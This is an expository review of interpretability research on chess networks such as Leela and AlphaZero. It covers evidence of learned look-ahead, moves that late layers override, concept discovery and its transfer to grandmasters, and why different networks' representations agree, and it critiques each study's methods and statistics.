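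In a single pass, a chess network receives only the current position and has a fixed number of layers, so if it looks ahead, it has to represent the later moves in its activations. Tree search, by contrast, runs the network again on each new position.

The alternative to look-ahead is a heuristic, a rule that depends only on features of the current position. For example, a network could learn to favour knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, without representing the capture of the queen that follows. The boundary isn't sharp, because a network could memorise a whole combination, such as a sacrifice on one square followed by checkmate on another. It would then use information about a later move without calculating anything. Experiments can show whether a network represents a later move and whether this affects its choice, but showing how the network arrived at that move is much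 harder. Mate threats can be read from AlphaZero's network, for instance, but this is only a hint of look-ahead.

### Puzzles that defeat a smaller network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a 15-layer Leela transformer, using its policy without search. They count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one the network must choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the same player's next move.

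They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept those that met three conditions:

- Leela gave at least 50% to each of the player's moves in the solution.
- A much smaller convolutional network gave none of those moves more than 10%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The second condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The third condition keeps only puzzles where the opponent's reply is fairly obvious, because otherwise the third move would have no definite right answer. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply captures the piece that just moved, often because the player has sacrificed it. The results therefore apply to a special kind of position, not ordinary play.

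A puzzle that the smaller network fails to solve may not require look-ahead. Leela's network has about 100 million parameters, compared with 390,000 in the smaller one, so it could solve the puzzle by having learned many more patterns. Jenner and colleagues therefore also had to examine what happens inside Leela's network.

### Copying the activations of one square

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move. A network that looks ahead should therefore use information about h4 to choose g6.

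Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researchers alter a copy of the puzzle so that the right move no longer works. They then run the network on the original puzzle, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the replaced activations contained something the network needed.

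The altered copy has to be chosen carefully, because some changes, such as adding a pawn that attacks g6, could also make a network that relies on heuristics less likely to play the move. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates for a typical puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but had little effect on the smaller network. In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there would block the rook on h4 from the black king in the corner, so the sacrifice would no longer lead to mate.

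They measured the effect in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Patching the destination of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. A comparison covered the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. The largest effect among them in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, even though picking the largest inflates the average.

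In the example, the square where patching has the most effect changes with depth, from h6 in early layers to h4 in middle layers and g6 in late layers. The input at h4 is the same in both versions of the position, so the network must have computed the difference there using information from other squares.

When the opponent's reply landed on a separate square, patching that square had little effect, although a player calculating the line would have to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

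### From the third move back to the first

Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads, which determine how much information passes from each square to every other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, a head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

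The network computes about 1.5 million attention entries for each position, so such a large effect from one entry is good evidence that a later move directly influences the choice of the first. But the effect was this large in only a minority of puzzles. When the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 entries mattered more than this one.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues inspected these connections and identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network calculates what happens after a rook reaches h4, it might use the rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there.

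To test this, the researchers chose puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. They blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that piece's destination square, except back to its starting square. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

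This experiment best distinguishes look-ahead from recall of a memorised combination, because a network recalling a combination wouldn't need to compute what a rook attacks from a square the rook hasn't reached. However, the same heads probably have simpler uses too, and blocking them could interfere with those.

### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move. Unlike a linear probe, it compares the activations of two squares:

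score(y) = (U · h_y) · (V · h₁) + c

Here h₁ is the list of activations at the first move's destination, h_y is the list at another square y, and training sets the weight tables U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts that the third move will go to the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same kind predicts the square that the piece comes from.

After layer 12, the first probe found the third move's destination in 92% of the puzzles set aside for testing. On an untrained copy of the network, it found only 15%. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for predicting the move, but Jenner and colleagues plot the accuracy for predicting its destination.

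The untrained network is a low baseline because a trained network represents threats and the squares that pieces can reach, and a probe that compares squares might combine these into a good guess at the third move. Training the same probe on the smaller network, which can't solve these puzzles, would show how much the probe can predict without look-ahead.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

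Diogo Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Probes still identified the destination of the seventh move more accurately than probes of an untrained network, but their accuracy was low. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so the network has at least a little information about the end of a four-move combination.

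The effect of patching depends heavily on which moves in a puzzle share a destination square. Cruz grouped puzzles on this basis. The table shows three patterns, each covering the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

| Destinations | What happens | Effect of patching the last destination |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
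| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece with which the opponent just replied | Weak |

The knight sacrifice on g6 belongs to the first pattern. In longer puzzles, the same ordering appeared for later moves, such as the third, fourth and fifth. Cruz therefore proposes that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances, which would be simpler than memorising a separate rule for each distance. However, Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

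The important heads also vary by puzzle. L12H12 matters most in the first pattern, especially when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in long lines without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where every move goes to a different square, patching any single head had little effect. A single network therefore seems to have several look-ahead mechanisms, so two networks could share only some of them.

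Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. To test whether the network represents alternatives, Cruz selected 609 positions with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of around one half. Patching the destination of one line's first move made the other line's first move more likely. This is unsurprising, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

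Patching the third move's destination in one line often had the same effect, which is more informative because it means that later moves in both lines influence the choice. When both lines fit the first pattern in the table, L12H12 carried information back within each line but not between them. The network can therefore represent two continuations at once, but this is much less than a tree search, which can keep adding lines as others fail.

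### Right moves that disappear

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe thousands of cases in which a network looks ahead successfully but still plays the wrong move. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result through the network's usual output. This gives a separate set of move probabilities for each layer.

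In a tournament between these versions of the network, layer 6 had an Elo rating of 997, layer 11 had 1117, layer 13 (the second to last) had 1670, and the full network had 2268. The full network still failed some puzzles that earlier layers had solved. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved.

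The solution to 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involves a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Yet in 97.0% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it chose.

Some of the right moves in earlier layers could be luck. Each layer produces its own move for each puzzle, and a layer that generally favours checks will solve some puzzles without looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. As before, patching the third move's destination had an unusually large effect. The two-square probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

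They also returned to the attention entry in L12H12 that links the third move to the first, using forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still preferred the right move. Removing that one entry took the right move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so look-ahead contributed to at least some of the solutions that the network later dropped.

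In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the feed-forward step that follows must have displaced it.

### A preference for safe play?

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to prefer safe moves, which usually works but overrides the right answer in these puzzles. Using Stockfish 8's formulas, they found that earlier layers put more weight on attacking the opponent's king, while later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

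To test this, they calculated the direction that would make the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

In the general set, the edit solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those in which no layer had ranked the right move first. The edit therefore probably did more than stop late layers from overriding the right move. It may have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps because many puzzle solutions are sacrifices and checks. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles fits the idea of an override, but those puzzles may also be easier for the edit to solve because an earlier layer had already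 ranked the right move first.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference carries over from ordinary games, where safe moves are more often correct. The aim of Leela's training doesn't explain it directly, because training on the forgotten puzzles would have pushed the policy towards the solution. When they ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move.

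If so, two networks could calculate the same winning line and still play different moves.

### Following a move through a second Leela network

Jenner and colleagues chose particular squares and heads to test. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to trace a move through the whole of BT4, a larger Leela network.

Each layer of BT4 has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward module, which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for each module. They replaced the feed-forward modules with transcoders, like those Monroe and colleagues trained on Maia-3, and each attention module with 16,384 small heads. Each head passes on a single number, and only 30 can be active on any square. They count both transcoder features and small heads as "features"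 in their analysis.

To find out which features matter for a move m, they removed them one at a time:

effect of feature f = P(m without f) − P(m)

For their main example, they kept the 200 features with the largest effects on each move, then measured how much removing one changed the others later in the network. The result is a diagram of features leading to a move, which they call a reasoning pathway. A pathway may leave out part of the calculation because the replacements are approximate, explaining more than 60% of the variation in each module's output.

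Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues changed several features to find out why:

| Change | Probability of the queen's checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three links that carry information about White's bishop from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
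| Make h7 look defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the actual board | 91.7% |

The first two changes make sense to a chess player. The bishop protects the queen on h7, and the move wouldn't be mate if Black's rook could take the queen. The effect of the g2 pawn is stranger, because the pawn has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence in this position. Their conclusion resembles the explanation for forgotten puzzles in the other Leela network, but it is based on a single position, which is unusual because BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

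This example doesn't test look-ahead, because the first move already gives checkmate. Another of their examples does, using the same moves as the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues: a knight sacrifice on g6, a pawn capture and a rook's checkmate on h4. In BT4's pathway for the knight move, features for a rook attack are active at h4, and an attention feature carries this information back to g6. BT4 therefore appears to use the same kind of route, but Lin and colleagues don't measure how often it does so in other puzzles.

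### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves in each position, using three measures:

- Path overlap is the number of features that appear in both pathways, divided by the number that appear in at least one.
- Path cohesion is the average effect that removing one feature has on later features in the same pathway.
- Path coupling is the average effect that removing a feature from one pathway has on later features in the other.

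The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. When BT4 strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63%, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 considers candidate moves in parallel.

The network's design could account for much of this separation. BT4 scores each move from the activations on the move's starting and destination squares, so different moves naturally depend on different parts of the board. When both moves had the same starting square, the overlap rose to 13.7%. Separate pathways could also consist entirely of heuristics, so these measures alone are not evidence of look-ahead.

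### How many networks does the evidence cover?

In the names of the Leela networks below, the numbers give the activations per square, the layers and the attention heads per layer.

| Study | Network | Evidence of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | T82-768x15x24h, retrained to ignore earlier positions | Patching, attention heads and probes on about 22,500 puzzles |
| Cruz | The same retrained network | The same methods on longer puzzles and alternative lines |
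| Sandmann and colleagues | The original T82-768x15x24h, with earlier positions | The same methods on 8,648 forgotten puzzles |
| Lin and colleagues | BT4-1024x15x32h | A pathway in an example puzzle |

Three of the four studies therefore examine essentially the same trained network. Together they make a good case that T82 uses information about later moves in some tactical positions, but they can't show that another training run would produce the same mechanism. BT4 is a separate network, but the evidence that it looks ahead is much weaker. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but didn't repeat the look-ahead tests on those networks.

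T82 and BT4 are both transformers with one token per square, and both calculate a move's score from its starting square and destination. This design encourages a network to gather information about a move on those squares, which is why Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves there. T82 also learned from search results that an earlier network in the Leela family helped produce, so its training wasn't independent of the rest of that family.

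None of the four studies tests for look-ahead in a second training run of the same network, in a convolutional network, or in a network trained on human games. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations may also look ahead, because its design and strength are similar to those of the network they studied. But similar strength is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Litman found that Maia-3 relies on deeper attention heads for forks at higher ratings, which is consistent with either look-ahead or better recognition of forks.

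Maia-3 and Leela-CF would be a good pair to test next because they share a design but not their training games. Researchers could choose puzzles that both networks solve, patch the third move's destination in each, and compare the effects with those in a second run of Leela-CF. They would first have to deal with Maia-3's earlier positions, as Jenner and colleagues did for T82. They would also have to search every head for a link from the third move back to the first, since a head with the same function as L12H12 could be anywhere in another network.

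The same patching could work in a convolutional network, which also has a set of activations for every square. But its filters connect only nearby squares, so it would need several layers to carry information from a distant square to the square of the first move. Such a network could look ahead as well as T82 without anything like L12H12.

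## Do chess engines hold concepts that people lack?

Linear probes can only find concepts that someone has already named and coded, so they can't find concepts that people lack. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns, which requires no labels, and could interpret several of them. But people are more likely to recognise familiar ideas in these patterns, because an unfamiliar concept is hard to tell from noise.

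In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas unfamiliar to people. They treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, so it doesn't have to match any word or formula. They kept a direction only if it helped to explain a plan of several moves, a weaker network could learn from examples of it, and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

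### Finding a direction behind a plan

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, starts with positions from AlphaZero's own games where its preferred move changed late in training. It compares the final network with a checkpoint at 512,000 training steps that was 75 Elo points weaker. The two networks preferred different moves in 3,974 positions from 1,308 games.

AlphaZero can change its preferred move late in training without learning a new concept. Separate runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, and a single run could also switch between two nearly equal moves. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by running AlphaZero's search and excluding pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

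They then compared the line that the search preferred with inferior lines that branch off from it at different moves. For each position, they looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

minimise |v|₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every depth t and branching point j

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth in an inferior line that branches off at point j. The term |v|₁ is the same penalty on large weights as in the earlier AlphaZero probes, and minimising it sets most weights to zero. If the preferred line works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality reverses.

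Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (4, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the inferior one, and after two moves they are (5, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 2). The first activation is higher by 3 in the preferred line both times, so v can put all its weight on that activation. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the formula as printed, so a working version needs to require a minimum difference.

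Such a direction is easy to find. A preferred line of ten moves with inferior lines at five branching points gives at most 50 inequalities, while layer 19 of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations. With that many weights to adjust, some direction will almost always satisfy them all, even if the lines differ for reasons specific to one position. So the evidence that a direction is a concept has to come from the filters that Schut and colleagues applied next.

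### Teaching a weaker network

For each direction, they searched for other positions where it also ranks the preferred line above an inferior one, and they call these positions prototypes. If a direction reflects only an accident of the position it came from, training a network on some of its prototypes shouldn't help the network with the rest.

The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network's first choice of move in fewer than 20% of a concept's test prototypes. They trained it on the other prototypes by minimising:

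loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

The sum runs over the training positions x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the move probabilities of the teacher, πₜ, and the student, πₛ, differ. After training, the researchers checked how often the student chose the teacher's move in the test prototypes.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. For the concepts shown, a student that had trained for 16,000 steps learned as much from 50 passes through a small set of prototypes as it would have from another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

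Any student might improve by copying a much stronger teacher, so Schut and colleagues trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than the first student on the concept's prototypes, but it also improved less on random positions, the kind it had trained on. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, perhaps because the search rates one line clearly above the others in each of them. Training a student on prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter control.

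The student also learned only to copy moves. Schut and colleagues don't report whether the direction v separates good lines from worse ones in the student's activations after training, so the student may have learned to find the moves another way.

This filter also doesn't show that independent engines share the concept. The student and teacher are the same network at different points in training, so they have the same design, inputs and early training. Even a second AlphaZero run with a different seed would be a stronger test, because its activations would have developed from different starting weights.

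### Does absence from human games make a concept new?

The second filter compares positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmaster games. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the activations vary. They then measured how well k directions from each set could rebuild a concept's vector v:

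novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

The error is the squared length of the part of v that the directions can't reproduce. If v has length 1, and the human directions leave an error of 0.40 while AlphaZero's leave 0.30, the novelty is 0.10. Schut and colleagues accepted a concept only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error than the human ones for every value of k they tried.

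This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the teaching stage. Of every 1,000 original directions, 24 passed the teaching stage and about 17 passed both filters.

Passing the novelty test does not establish that people lack a concept. In the example above, human games account for 60% of the concept's squared length, yet it would pass if AlphaZero's directions accounted for more at every k. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, so their vectors may fit those games better whether or not the ideas are new. Schut and colleagues could test for this by extracting directions from human games in the same way. If nearly as many of those passed, the filter's results would mostly reflect where the positions came from.

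Schut and colleagues used a related comparison to decide which layers to search. They counted the independent directions, or rank, in the activations from each set of games:

| Source of the games | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |

They searched layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games had clearly higher ranks than human games, and they treat the difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. They point out that the input ranks are almost equal, so AlphaZero's positions don't seem to be more varied to begin with.

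But the rank of the input mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares, while later layers respond to combinations of pieces. Two sets of games could have the same pieces on the same squares but in very different combinations. The analysis used 17,184 positions, slightly more than the number of activations in the largest layer, so the sample size did not cap the rank, but more games could still add directions. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show whether a difference of 412 directions, about 5%, is unusual.

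Even a perfect comparison of games wouldn't measure what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works, so the filter could accept a concept that people already have. The filter could also reject a concept that people lack, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network. The network might represent an idea in a position from a human game even if neither player noticed the idea.

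The date of the human games also matters, because a concept that was new when AlphaZero learned it may have since become familiar to players. Players have studied AlphaZero's published games since 2017, and Schut and colleagues cite research on whether players have adopted its ideas.

### Four grandmasters, 13 concepts

Testing people is a better way to find out whether they know a concept. Schut and colleagues recruited four leading grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. They gave each player three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players got the same concept.

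In the first phase, the players tried to solve the puzzles. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without the concept being named or described. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. According to the preprint, the first and third phases lasted two hours each and the second lasted one hour. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

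| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that even if the study phase had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

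That standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles, so if two concepts fell by at least one puzzle each, the other eight must have gained a total of at least 13. Spreading those gains as evenly as possible, with five concepts gaining two puzzles and three gaining one, still gives a standard error of about 0.32. The improvement would still be statistically significant by the usual standard, but much less clearly so.

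A larger problem is that the study had no control for practice. The players may have learned from the solutions that the natural-looking move is usually wrong in these puzzles, and knowing this would help with every concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, because a random split of so few puzzles can easily be uneven.

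The test on networks did include a comparison with random positions, and a similar control would work for people. Each player could take a test on four concepts, study the solutions for only two, and then take a second test on all four. If scores rose as much on the unstudied concepts as on the studied ones, the cause would be practice or a general change of approach.

In the first test, before seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found its move in a quarter of the puzzles, and one of them found it in six of 16. They may have found some of those moves by calculation or luck, but these ideas were not entirely out of reach. A player who misses the move may lack the concept, or may know it but not see that it applies. Similarly, when Maia-2 predicted a blunder, its activations often contained the fact that the move failed to account for.

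### A bishop's detour

One puzzle illustrates these concepts. For White's ninth move, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, which develops the bishop and supports the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5. In its main line, Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

The bishop is now on the square the grandmaster chose, and it is again Black's turn. The only difference is that Black has moved a pawn to h6, which leaves the king more exposed after Black castles.

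White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual values. The queen has reached d4 through a series of captures. On move 12, Black's knight moves to g4, which lets Black's bishop attack the queen. White takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has no immediate win, but according to Schut and colleagues, White is better if Black has a pawn on h6 and lost if not.

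Strong players know about provoking a weakness and about sacrificing a queen for long-term advantages. It seems unusual, though, to provoke a weakness in order to make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that AlphaZero differs from people more in when it applies and combines basic ideas than in the ideas themselves.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, which looks quite different, AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2 and, in one line, later pushes a pawn to b4, in front of its own king, to gain space. The grandmaster missed both ideas in the first test. His score on this concept was zero out of four in that test and two out of four after he studied the solutions.

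Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. Their graph of how the concept relates to known ones links it to space and to recapturing material. The direction v groups these puzzles together, but it might be a combination of several familiar concepts. To test this, researchers could fit v as a weighted sum of the directions for known concepts and check whether the remainder still separates good lines from inferior ones.

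*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* cites the study as evidence of "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans". The results support the weaker claim that AlphaZero finds plans that top players often miss, and that those players agreed with it more often after spending an hour with its solutions. The results don't establish that each group of puzzles depends on a single concept, or that people lacked that concept before.

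### Contrasting good and bad plans in Leela

Outside researchers can also look for unnamed concepts in Leela. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) builds on the preprint by Schut and colleagues. Poupart trained one sparse autoencoder to find features that recur across many pairs of good and inferior lines, rather than finding a separate direction for each position.

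The autoencoder receives the activations for a starting position together with those for a later position in one of the lines. It divides its features into two groups. The c-features should describe what the lines have in common, and the d-features what distinguishes them. Besides the usual terms for accuracy and sparsity, the training minimises:

|c⁺ − c⁻|₁ + |d⁺ × d⁻|₁

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign the inferior one. If a c-feature has the value 3 in one line and 2 in the other, it adds 1 to the loss. A d-feature with those values adds 6, but one with the values 3 and 0 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes d-features to be active in only one of the two lines.

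Poupart used positions from about 20,000 games between engines. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, about 73 of which were active at a time, and explained 81% of the variation in the activations.

It was much worse at separating good plans from bad ones. A linear probe that used the d-features to tell whether a position came from a preferred line had an F1 score of 0.566, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. With the c-features, which should contain no such information, the score was 0.537. With all the features together, it was still only 0.578.

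The labels may be part of the problem. Poupart chose the lines from the network's outputs, without AlphaZero's full tree search. In test matches, the best selection rule played about as well as the network's policy alone, so some of the "inferior" lines may have been just as good. Schut and colleagues used a stronger method to evaluate each line and discarded cases where the difference was small.

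Poupart presents two hand-picked features, one that seems to respond to the safety of pieces and another that seems to respond to threats by a rook. Players already have names for both. Other features respond mainly to a single square, such as a1, or to one particular line of play. The method can find features without chess labels, but it hasn't yet produced a concept that looks new to people.

Features for concepts that people have not named are difficult to score. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post on the coverage measure that Karvonen and colleagues used, describes comparing features with about 1,000 properties that code can check, from a knight on f3 to a pinned piece. A feature for an unnamed concept would match none of these properties well and would look like a failure.

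### Would a second engine find the same concept?

No published study appears to have tested whether an unnamed concept from one chess engine recurs in an independently trained one. Poupart made a small comparison using ordinary sparse autoencoders on four checkpoints of a ten-layer Leela model. For two of the checkpoints, Poupart checked whether features responded most strongly to the same examples, and suggested that earlier layers contain more universal features. But some of the overlap could come from features that are active almost everywhere, and checkpoints of one model are no more independent than Schut and colleagues' teacher and student.

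Poupart leaves a joint autoencoder for several models to future work. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has since introduced one for vision models. The autoencoder turns any one model's activations into a shared set of features, then uses those features to predict the other models' activations. If a feature computed from one model helps predict another's activations, it probably represents something that both models respond to.

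The method could be applied to chess by running Leela-CF and Maia-3 on the same positions and looking for features found only in Leela-CF. Since Maia-3 was trained on human games, those features would be candidates for ideas that people rarely use. They would still need to be checked against a second training run of Leela-CF, because a feature missing from Maia-3 might also be missing from another network trained exactly as Leela-CF was.

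Researchers could test AlphaZero's concepts in Leela without AlphaZero's weights, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the grandmaster study. They would first check whether Leela's search prefers AlphaZero's lines. If it does, they could use half of a concept's puzzles to fit a direction in Leela's activations that separates good lines from inferior ones, then test it on the other half. For comparison, they would repeat this with groups that mix puzzles from different concepts. If the original groups gave better results, Leela's activations would reflect some of the same structure that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero. But each concept has only about eight different puzzles, so the test would have to combine results from all 13 concepts and could still miss a modest effect.

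## Is the agreement caused by the game or by what the training shares?

Networks with very different training encode where the pieces are, and material plays a large role in both AlphaZero's and Stockfish's networks. Chess itself may explain this agreement, but so may other things that most of these networks share, such as a design, a set of human games or the tests that researchers ran on them.

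### Six possible causes

The rules of chess are the simplest explanation for the agreement. A network can't reliably predict legal moves without some record of where the pieces are, however good the players are. If the rules cause the agreement, networks trained on random legal moves should show it too, and changing the rules should change what the networks represent.

Playing well requires additional features, such as whether a king is exposed, which matters only to players who care about the result. If this explains the agreement, networks should become more alike as they get stronger, whether they learned from human games or from self-play, and networks trained on random moves should lack these features.

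Human games also contain habits that neither the rules nor good play requires, such as fashions in openings. Features that come from these habits should appear in Maia and in language models trained on Lichess games, but not in AlphaZero. The estimate of the players' skill is probably one of these features.

Some engines inherit features from others. Stockfish 14, for instance, was trained partly on Leela's evaluations. A network trained this way should resemble its teacher more than it resembles an unrelated network of the same strength, and repeat some of the teacher's mistakes.

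Architecture and input format can also make networks alike. If they are the cause, networks with the same design should resemble each other even after learning from different games, and part of the resemblance should exist before training. Leela's input, for example, presents the board from the side of the player to move, so Leela doesn't have to learn to distinguish that player's pieces from the opponent's.

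The agreement may also come from the measurements. Researchers who test two networks for the same list of concepts can only find concepts on that list. The test positions matter too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input data as well as on the model. In human games, the side with more material is usually winning, so a network that tracks material can look like one that tracks the expected result. Such agreement should weaken when the positions change, as probe accuracy did on Chess960, or when researchers use methods without labels.

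### What pairs of models have in common

The table shows which of these causes could explain an agreement between the two models in each of four pairs. The move-text model is one like Karvonen's, trained on human games.

| Pair | Rules | Trained to play well | Human games | One learned from the other | Design and input | Probes and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AlphaZero seeds | Same | Both | Neither | No | Same | Same |
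| AlphaZero and a move-text model | Same | Only AlphaZero, though the other imitates players who try to win | Only the move-text model | No | Different | Different so far |
| Stockfish and a transformer trained on its evaluations | Same | Both | Neither learns to predict human moves | Yes | Different | Different so far |
| Maia-3 and Leela-CF | Same | Only Leela-CF | Only Maia-3 | No | Nearly the same | Different so far |

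Agreement is most informative when models share little, because fewer shared causes could explain it. If two AlphaZero training runs that differ only in their random seed both represent king safety, the cause could be the rules of chess, good play, the shared design or the probe. Disagreement is most informative when models share a lot. If the same two runs prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, only chance during training can explain it.

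AlphaZero and a move-text model are the best pair for finding agreement that comes from chess itself. If the same test found the same feature in both, the likely causes would be the rules and the demands of good play. Researchers would still have to run the test on untrained copies of the models, because the test itself could produce the agreement.

Comparing Stockfish with its student can't show whether they agree because the student copied Stockfish or because both evaluate positions well. Telling these apart requires a third network that is equally strong but has no connection to Stockfish. A difference between Maia-3 and Leela-CF probably comes from their games and training targets, but a similarity could come from their shared design.

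A more complete experiment would train two designs on two sets of games, with two seeds for each combination. The eight networks would form 28 pairs. Four pairs would differ only in seed, eight in seed and design, eight in seed and games, and eight in all three. If changing the games lowered the similarity much more than changing the design did, the games would matter more.

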